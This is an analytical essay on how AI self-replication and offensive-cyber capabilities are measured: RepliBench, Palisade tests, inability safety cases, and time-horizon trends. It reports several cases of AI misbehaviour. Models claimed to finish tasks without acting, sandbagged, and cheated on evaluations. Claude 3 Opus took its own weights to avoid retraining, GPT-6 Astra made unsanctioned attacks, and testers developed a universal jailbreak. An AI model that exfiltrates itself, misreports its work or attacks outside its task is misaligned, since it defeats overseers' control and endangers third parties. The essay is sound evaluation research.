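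An inability argument that depends on well-guarded weights fails for an open-weight model, because nobody has to steal the weights. Such arguments can also become outdated quickly for closed models. In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability. If replication skills follow the same pattern, an open-weight model will have them within a year of the leading closed model. Palisade's results suggest that they do, since the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, matched GPT-5.4's score of 33%.

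The premise about coverage is less demanding than it looks in one respect and more demanding in another. If an agent really does need every component, an evaluator only has to show that it lacks one, and gaps elsewhere in the benchmark do no harm. But the evaluator has to cover all the alternative ways of doing that one component. Suppose an agent can get a computer by renting one through a bank account (B), by paying with cryptocurrency (K) or by breaking into one (H). In the notation of fault trees, the requirement is

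B + K + H,

and the agent lacks the capability only if it fails at all three. AISI's published examples of obtaining resources involve accounts, payments, identity checks and persuading people to hand over money. The evidence on breaking in comes mainly from its separate cyber tests, so RepliBench scores alone cannot settle whether a model could get a computer.

RepliBench tasks are simplified, so a model that lacks the skill to open an account on a mock website is unlikely to manage it on the real one. The bigger problem in interpreting a failure is that the model may have had the skill but not made the effort. In April 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some models claim to have completed tasks without taking any action, others refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and others skip important steps that seemed ethically dubious. A model could also fail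 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though AISI had not detected a model doing so unprompted.

Refusals can greatly change a score. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs in Palisade's test. It succeeded in 33% of the remaining runs, or 15% of all runs if refusals count as failures. The higher figure is the relevant one for an argument that a model can't replicate, because someone who wanted it to replicate would look for a way around the refusals.

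Weak elicitation has the same effect. AISI warns in the trends report that it may underestimate what models can do at their best, because it often cannot fine-tune them, does not give them as much computing time as they could use, and does not always build a scaffold for the task. In Air and colleagues' tests, for example, agents that took control of a machine but did not finish the copy usually failed because a file transfer timed out or because they ran out of room in the context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once. A competent programmer could probably fix both problems without improving the model.

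Even when a model performs as well as it can, a few failures are weak evidence that it cannot do a task. A model with a true success rate of p fails ten independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four could therefore plausibly fail all ten. GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 of the runs that it did not refuse, and the same calculation puts its success rate on that task below about 3.5%. This is good evidence about GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, but it did not predict the performance of GPT-5.4, which came out four months later and succeeded in a third of its runs.

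By the third quarter of 2025, there were also fewer failures to cite as evidence that a model could not replicate. The top model succeeded nearly half the time even on the weakest of the four capabilities. An evaluator arguing that such a model could not replicate would have had to rely on the hardest individual tasks, and then show that the model could not avoid those tasks by taking an easier route.

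### From component scores to a complete replication

AISI does not claim the converse, that a model able to do every component could replicate. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of completing all four is

0.6^4 = 0.13, or 13%.

The same calculation with AISI's four top scores from 2025 gives 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%, on the generous assumption that one model achieved all four.

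Retries raise the figure sharply. An agent that can attempt the whole sequence up to ten times has a 75% chance of completing it at least once (1 − 0.87^10). If it instead gets three tries at each stage, it passes each stage with probability 1 − 0.4^3 = 0.936, and all four with probability 0.936^4, or 77%. But some stages may not allow a second try. A failed attempt to take weights from a developer's servers could alert the security team. If the agent gets only one try at that stage and three at each of the others, its chance of passing all four falls to 49%.

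How often an agent completes the whole sequence also depends on the correlation between stages. An agent that succeeds at each of four stages in 60% of runs could complete the sequence in anywhere from 0% to 60% of runs. The rate is 60% if the same runs succeed at every stage and 0% if no run succeeds at all four.

Suppose half of all targets are poorly secured and half are well secured. The agent passes each stage 90% of the time on the first kind and 30% on the second, so its average is still 60%. Its chance of completing all four stages on a random target is (0.9^4 + 0.3^4)/2, or 33%, compared with 13% in the original example. But ten attempts at the same target now give it only a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 75%, because an agent that starts on a well-secured target will probably keep failing. If it can switch to a new random target after each attempt, its chance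 rises to 98%. A model's chance of success in the real world may therefore depend as much on how many targets it can try as on its score against one target.

The average success rate across stages can be much higher than the overall success rate, as it was in Palisade's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The model took control of the machine in every run and copied the weights in 86% of runs. It started the copy in 81% of the runs that got that far, and got an answer from the copy in 23% of the runs that remained. The four rates average 73%, but only 16% of runs succeeded from start to finish. With Opus 4.6, the success rate at the last stage rose to 85%, which accounts for most of the increase in the overall rate to 81%. A low success rate at one stage can therefore keep the overall rate low until a single new release raises it sharply.

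The same gap probably existed in mid-2025, when two models averaged over 60% on RepliBench's components. AISI does not name them, so an exact comparison is impossible. But Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two leading models released that May and August, completed Palisade's sequence in only 6% and 0% of runs, even though the targets had no real defences. These results support AISI's view at the time that models were unlikely to replicate in the real world, but they do not support the same conclusion about Opus 4.6.

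In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because they had only two studies, one that supported the capability and one, RepliBench, that counted weakly against it. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication.

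Uuk and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities responsibly under realistic conditions. The evidence may therefore stay weak even if models gain these abilities, so a lack of proof under realistic conditions is not very reassuring.

### Instructed and spontaneous replication

The trends report defines self-replication as unprompted but measures it with RepliBench's instructed tasks. Its headline figure means that by 2025 the best models completed component tasks set by AISI 60% of the time, but the definition could lead a reader to conclude that models were copying themselves unasked in 60% of tests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a post from the same month, is clearer because it drops the words about prompting from the definition and adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try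 to replicate on its own.

Some cases also fall between following an order and acting unprompted. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it the chance to take its own weights. It did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers hadn't ordered the model to take its weights, but they had given it a motive. The result shows that a model can be inclined to take its weights under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in ordinary use.

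AISI has begun to measure uninstructed behaviour directly in hacking but not in replication. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked models only to complete a cyber evaluation and recorded whether they attacked anything outside it. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The simulations followed real cases, including one in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In a similar test of replication, testers would give an agent an ordinary task and a chance to copy itself, then count how often it did.

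A model could escape human control by replicating on its own initiative only if it were able to replicate, inclined to do so, and able to get past any monitoring in place. RepliBench measures only the ability to replicate. The 2023 scores were so low that such an escape was very unlikely, whatever the models were inclined to do. The 2025 scores are too high to support the same conclusion, but they do not show that an escape was likely.

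Replication scores bear more directly on deliberate misuse. A person who releases a self-copying agent tells it to copy itself, just as AISI does in its tests, so the model's own inclination matters much less. That person could also provide the weights and the first computer, so the later stages matter most.

As it becomes harder to argue that models are incapable of causing a loss of control, safety arguments have to rely more on what models are inclined to do and whether humans would catch them. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after developers and testers disclosed incidents in which models did things during cyber evaluations that nobody had told them to do.

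## Cyber tasks graded by human skill

Developers can make an inability argument about hacking as well as replication. AISI's November 2024 post, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, says this argument is implicit whenever someone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe. The post introduced a paper in which AISI researchers and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out the argument step by step for cyber-attacks.

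### From an attacker to a claim about a model

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts with the claim that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody could test that claim directly, so the paper breaks it into narrower claims until a test result can support each one.

They first separate familiar kinds of attack from new kinds that AI might make possible. A developer can test for the familiar kinds, but it can only watch for the new ones after release and be ready to take the model offline. With an open-weight model it can't even do that, because other people hold copies.

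The developer then describes each familiar threat as a combination of attacker, method and target. In the paper's example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 to spend. The method is finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the water or energy supply. The worry is "uplift", meaning that the person performs like a more skilled attacker when using the model. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, and the tier above the non-expert is the "cybersecurity apprentice".

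The attacker in the example needs to find a weakness and exploit it, so the developer picks a set of tasks to test each skill. These proxy tasks stand in for an attack on a real power station, and they are good proxies if a model that fails them would very probably fail at the real attack too. The developer also needs a threshold, ideally the score that human apprentices reach with only internet search to help them.

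Testers then run the model on the tasks. If it scores below the apprentices, and the testers can show that this was the best it could do, the developer can claim that the model doesn't raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

The developer doesn't have to repeat all this for every threat. It tests the easiest ones and reasons that a model unable to help with those won't be able to help with harder ones. This assumes that models acquire skills in roughly the same order as people.

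Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A company rushing to release a model might pick tasks the model does badly on. Scores on separate skills may not reflect ability at the whole attack. A state could train the model further on a private collection of software flaws that the testers never see. Thresholds are also hard to set, because volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real criminals. The template works best for weak models. AISI says confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tasks or the threshold then start to matter.

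### Capture-the-flag tasks and the four levels

The template's proxy tasks and the self-contained tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite are all capture-the-flag tasks. Typically, the agent gets access to a small practice system, such as a website or a program, in which the designers have left a weakness. The agent has to find the weakness and use it to read the flag, which is stored where an ordinary user can't reach it.

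The designers can make the flaw as obvious or obscure as they like. In the discovery tasks that Goemans and colleagues propose, an easy task involves a known flaw and comes with a short description of it, while a hard one involves a complex new flaw that existing scanning tools would miss.

AISI's suite covers web exploitation, cryptography, finding and exploiting software flaws, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

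AISI grades each task by the kind of person who could do it. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026. That month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the make-up of a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

| Level | Who could do the task | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little or no security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
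| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years in security, a less skilled hacker for hire, or an opportunistic criminal | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years in security, or a specialist in one area, such as a ransomware developer | 19 |
| Expert | A veteran of at least ten years with deep knowledge of several areas of attack and defence | 8 |

These levels match the second to fifth of the seven attacker tiers. The suite has no level for the top two tiers, which are states that can spend millions of dollars and many months on one operation.

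### How far to trust the grades

The summary of AISI's trends report defines an apprentice as someone with less than one year of experience, but the glossary gives one to three years. The glossary is the better guide because Goemans and colleagues and AISI's July 2026 post also use one to three years. Someone who read only the summary would take an apprentice task to be work for a trainee, when it may need someone with three years of experience.

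Even with a settled definition, a score of 50% on apprentice tasks doesn't mean that a model is half as good as an apprentice, because a human apprentice would also fail some of the tasks, perhaps many. The trends report plots models against human experts' scores on the same questions for biology, but its cyber chart has no human baseline. In its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. The template's threshold depends on how often an apprentice would succeed, which experts' times don't show.

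The bigger problem is that a task can be hard for people and easy for a model, or the other way round. AISI acknowledges this, and its results include an example. The suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the token limit. Yet it failed roughly 30% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, so its failures must have been on tasks that an expert could finish in less than eight hours.

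One likely reason is that part of a veteran's advantage over a beginner is knowing about old flaws, odd file formats and obscure tools. A model may have read more about these in training than any one person could. Irregular, which also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, found that the model could sometimes perform complex tasks requiring niche knowledge that most expert operators lack.

On average, tasks graded as needing more human skill are also harder for models. GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the three lower levels and about 70% on the top one. But a model could be good at one dangerous skill despite scoring low on simpler tasks, so testing only the easiest threats can't rule that skill out.

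### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks. AISI put the figure at just over 10% for early 2024 and 50% for the best models of 2025. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025. One did so that year, but AISI did not name it or give its success rate.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. OpenAI published results for that model in its system card, and AISI published slightly different ones in its own write-up, which Digital Watch summarises in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

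| Model | Level | Success rate | Token budget per attempt | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, late 2023 | Apprentice | Under 9% | Probably 2.5 million | AISI |
| Best models, 2025 | Apprentice | 50% | Probably 2.5 million | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Expert | 73% | 50 million | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Expert | 66.7% | 50 million | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | Expert | 52.4% | 50 million | OpenAI |
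| GPT-5.5 | Expert | 71.4% | 50 million | Digital Watch |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Expert | 68.6% | 50 million | Digital Watch |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert | 48.6% | 50 million | Digital Watch |

The trends report gives no token budget for its cyber chart. The budget was probably 2.5 million tokens, because AISI used that figure when it replotted the two lower levels in April 2026, for models going back to November 2022. If so, the two apprentice figures can be compared.

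The expert figures from 2026 can also be compared with one another, but not with the apprentice figures. The models that solved nearly three quarters of the expert tasks had 20 times as many tokens to spend as those that had solved half of the apprentice tasks months earlier. Models solved about 8% of the suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The first expert success, in 2025, can't be compared with these figures either, because AISI published neither a success rate nor a token budget for it.

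The 2026 percentages also show how few expert tasks there are. Every expert success rate in the table is a whole number of successes out of 105, which fits 21 tasks with five attempts at each. OpenAI's margins of error fit too. It reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts (its pass@5), with a margin of 12.9 percentage points. That would be 19 tasks out of 21, for which the standard error is

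√(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) = 0.066, or 6.6 points.

A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which gives 12.9 points.

With so few tasks, the ranking of the top two models means little. Out of 105 attempts, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 77 successes to 70 in the first report, in April, but trailed it by 72 to 75 in the second. New attempts or a slightly different version of the model could easily cause shifts of this size. Their lead over GPT-5.4, which had 55 successes, is more convincing, though even there OpenAI's margins of error overlap.

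The pass@5 figure, which counts tasks solved at least once in five attempts, matters as much as the average because an attacker may be able to retry freely. By this measure, GPT-5.4 solved 15 of the 21 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 19.

### Saturation and the July 2026 results

By the spring of 2026, most of the suite was saturated, meaning that models scored so near the maximum that the scores no longer distinguished them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the lower-difficulty tasks, and an AISI chart reproduced by The Decoder showed it at 99% on practitioner tasks. Every leading model had been fully solving the basic tasks since at least February. That would be a remarkably quick rise from the 50% on apprentice tasks in the trends report, which covered models released up to October 2025, but the "basic" tasks may not be exactly the same as those apprentice tasks.

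Models still failed some expert-level tasks. But without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates across the suite were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI said some of the latest models were at the limit of what the suite can measure.

In July 2026, AISI used the 70-task subset to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Each open model matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with the full suite and 50 million tokens.

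Saturation weakens this comparison. The two lower levels make up 43 of the 70 tasks, so a model that solved only those would score 61%. If it also solved every practitioner task, it would score 89%. Two models can therefore have similar averages but differ substantially on the eight expert tasks. AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 kept pace at all four levels is better evidence than the average, but at the top level it depends on only 40 attempts per model.

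The same post shows how cheap these skills have become. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The $1,000 that Goemans and colleagues allow a non-expert would pay for about 65 such tasks with Opus 4.6 and 163 with GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by trying again.

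Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did not catch up with the leading closed models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below them on preliminary tests, which included writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. (CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

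The leading models solve every apprentice task, so their developers can't use the template's worked example, which argues that a model falls short of an apprentice. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so some successes may overstate skill, but the true scores would have to be far lower for the argument to work. Developers have to rely on safeguards instead. AISI's specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

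### What a self-contained task leaves out

An agent in a capture-the-flag task knows which system to attack and that the system has a weakness. A real attacker has to find or guess both, and after a day of finding nothing doesn't know whether to keep looking or move on. Choosing a target is a separate skill that needs a different kind of test. When CAISI examined GPT-5.5 before its release, its specialists worked with the model on target selection, among other things, and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

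A real attack also chains many steps together. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 92% on isolated challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 26% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. It solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as length, so chaining may not explain the whole gap, but the score on isolated challenges was clearly a poor guide to the score on long scenarios.

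Agents also usually aren't penalised for being noisy. An agent can try a thousand passwords or crash the practice system without raising an alarm, and the flag still counts. Irregular tested evasion separately, and GPT-5.5 averaged 54%, its lowest score on the isolated challenges. Irregular also listed operational security, which includes staying hidden, among the limits on using the model in real attacks.

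Some attacks don't begin with a software flaw. Goemans and colleagues list targeted phishing as a separate method of harm. A low score on reverse engineering or cryptography would be no evidence that a model can't write a convincing email.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that the two stronger models in the GPT-5.6 family could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits. In its tests, neither could autonomously carry out a complete attack against a hardened target.

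## Measuring cyber capability by the length of the task

AISI's four difficulty levels rank tasks but don't measure how many times harder an expert task is than an apprentice one, so they don't give a rate of progress. AISI therefore also estimates how long each task in its narrow cyber suite would take a human expert, because hours are easier to compare. It uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability such as 50% or 80%.

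METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take people from one second to about 30 hours. AISI applied the same method to hacking.

### From attempts to a time horizon

For most of the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues based task length on the times of skilled professionals who worked in the same environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, so a single slow expert has less influence than in an ordinary average. When nobody had completed a task under these conditions, the researchers estimated its length.

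An agent then attempts every task several times, and the evaluator records how often it succeeds. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. For each model, h and β are set to the values that make its actual successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling the task time always reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten.

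The same curve gives the horizon at any other level of reliability. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the horizon at probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used. The ratio is roughly a quarter, so β was close to 1. With β = 1 the curve simplifies to p = h/(h + t), and the model's predicted chance on a four-hour task is 59/(59 + 240), or 20%.

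AISI's main cyber figures use the 80% threshold. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies when the model gets 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in the narrow suite. The token cap makes models from different years comparable, but the resulting figures understate what the newer ones can do.

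The 16 minutes measure difficulty and have little to do with how long the agent runs. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an 80% horizon doesn't mean an 80% chance at each one. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

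Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. An agent that checks 10,000 websites for the same simple flaw is also repeating a short task. It could do a lot of damage this way, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues measured how fast horizons are growing by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth. If the line rises from 10 minutes to 40 over a year, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is six months. For software tasks, they found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. AISI fits its curve only to models that were the most capable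 at the time.

The slope of the line, which gives the doubling time, is more reliable than any single horizon. If AISI's experts all took twice as long as the best people in the field, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Estimated horizon lengths vary a lot between studies. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five public sets of cyber tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. AISI put the figure for mid-2025 at over an hour. The two estimates differ about tenfold, although both used the same method to measure the same kind of skill in the same year.

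In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In its trends report the following month, AISI described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time at 80% reliability had fallen to 4.7 months, a figure it published in May. That estimate measures growth since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared.

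The two estimates lead to very different horizons within two years. An eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year, and a 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower trend reaches 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. The faster trend reaches 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

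AISI describes the change as an acceleration. Some of the change probably comes from the choice of starting date, because the chart in the trends report goes back to early 2023 and the February estimate doesn't. The starting date also matters in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), where the doubling time on the same software tasks is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

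Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar pattern in hacking when it tested models with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's estimated doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. So progress seems to have sped up around 2024. AISI's two estimates are much weaker evidence that it sped up again between November and February.

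Public statements have simplified these numbers. When British ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April 2026 to warn them about AI-assisted attacks, Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reported that AI cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every four months. Doubling exactly every four months would mean an eightfold increase in a year, compared with 5.9-fold for AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. AISI's figure also describes growth only in the length of task that a model can do in AISI's tests. Nobody has shown that the number of successful attacks, or the damage they do, grows at the same rate.

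### Two models above both trends

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above both of AISI's trend lines. A horizon of 16 minutes would take about 26 months to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite, if it doubled every 4.7 months, and 44 months if it doubled every eight. Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six.

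Other benchmarks show a smaller jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can construct exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. If time horizons kept pace with the index, a seven-month lead would correspond to a time horizon about 2.8 times as long as the trend predicts, using AISI's faster doubling time. That is still a large jump for one model, but much smaller than results on AISI's longest tasks seem to suggest.

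AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Results from these two models could hardly settle the question, because both came out in the same month and estimating a trend's slope requires models released at different times.

### How firm are the estimates?

AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks. It relies on experts' estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. METR found that about 80% of individual timings on its own software tasks fell within a factor of three of the task's true length. About 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four, so a task that an expert estimates at eight hours could plausibly take two.

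These errors tend to bias the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are disproportionately ones that were overestimated, which makes the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The 80% horizon tends to be too short, because it falls when a model fails a task that was rated short but is really long. METR's rough correction would shorten Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on software tasks by 25% to 40% and lengthen its 80% horizon by perhaps 20%, though METR is very unsure of both figures. If AISI's tasks have the same problem, its 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than too long.

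Such errors can also distort the trend if they are worse for long tasks than for short ones. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives 3.2 doublings over 15 months. If overestimated task lengths had made the final horizon twice its true length without affecting the first, the true number would be 2.2 doublings, and the doubling time would be 6.8 months.

The measured length of a task also depends on which humans are timed. When METR gave some of its own software issues to contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Similarly, an employee who knows a company's network would need much less time to hack it than an outsider. AISI accepts that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed, but argues that human timings are still a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. That seems right, though it doesn't make the timings a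 precise measure.

AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so the choice of tasks may matter even more than the timings. It acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find easier or harder. METR's experience suggests how large the effect could be. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its long tasks from 14 to 31. With the larger suite, GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon was 55% higher, that of one version of GPT-4 was 57% lower, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Even METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

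AISI's trend is based on few models, so AISI checked whether it depended on any one of them. When AISI left out each model in turn, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to between 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth per year. This check is useful, but it tests only the choice of models. All the models attempted the same tasks, with the same human times, so removing one would not correct any fault in the tasks or times.

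METR's software results are a better test because they come from different tasks and different human experts. From METR's data, AISI calculated that the 80% horizon for software had doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Both figures are close to 4.7 months, so the fast growth is unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's puzzles.

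The two studies still share a method and many of the same models, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. They also share a preference for tidy tasks with clear goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points. A real intrusion would score high on such a scale. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so messiness is a reason to doubt the absolute horizons more than the trend. (None of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16, so the finding may not extend to very messy work.)

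The table sets these estimates side by side.

| Source | Skill | Reliability | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Probably since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | About five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
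| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
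| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software | 80% | Since September 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The horizon doubles in less than a year by every estimate, and in less than six months by those that start in 2024. But the estimates vary widely. Peters and Lyptus Research both applied METR's method to hacking over a period of years, and one found a doubling time about half as long as the other's. These data are therefore not precise enough to support a forecast that depends on the difference between four months and six.

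### When models stop failing

A horizon estimates where a model begins to fail, so it can't be calculated without failures. If a model succeeds on every attempt, the fit always improves as h increases, so no finite value is best. If a model fails 5% of the time at every length, the best curve is a flat line at 95%, which never falls to 80%, so there is no 80% horizon. Without its token cap, AISI is in roughly this position.

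With the cap in place, AISI can still calculate a horizon, but for the latest models the upper end of the range is very uncertain. No task lasts longer than 12 hours, so AISI can't tell from the data how quickly reliability would fall on longer tasks.

Even a perfect score on the longest tasks leaves a model's time horizon uncertain. A model able to solve 80% of all cyber tasks of that length would have a 26% chance of solving six chosen at random (0.8^6), and one able to solve only 61% would still have a 5% chance. Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon could therefore be anywhere from somewhat below eight hours to several days.

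The fitted curve can also behave strangely near the top of a suite. In a 2026 analysis, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results on software tasks and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The original curve was shallow because the model had failed a few easy tasks, and with almost no long tasks to constrain it, a shallow curve falls to 50% only at a much longer task length.

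AISI's suite is exposed to the same problem, because the tasks GPT-5.5 still failed when it had enough tokens were ones that take people less than eight hours. When a model's failures depend so little on how long a task takes people, a curve based on task length is little help in identifying what the model can't do.

METR reached the same limit. In May 2026, it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results page and warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

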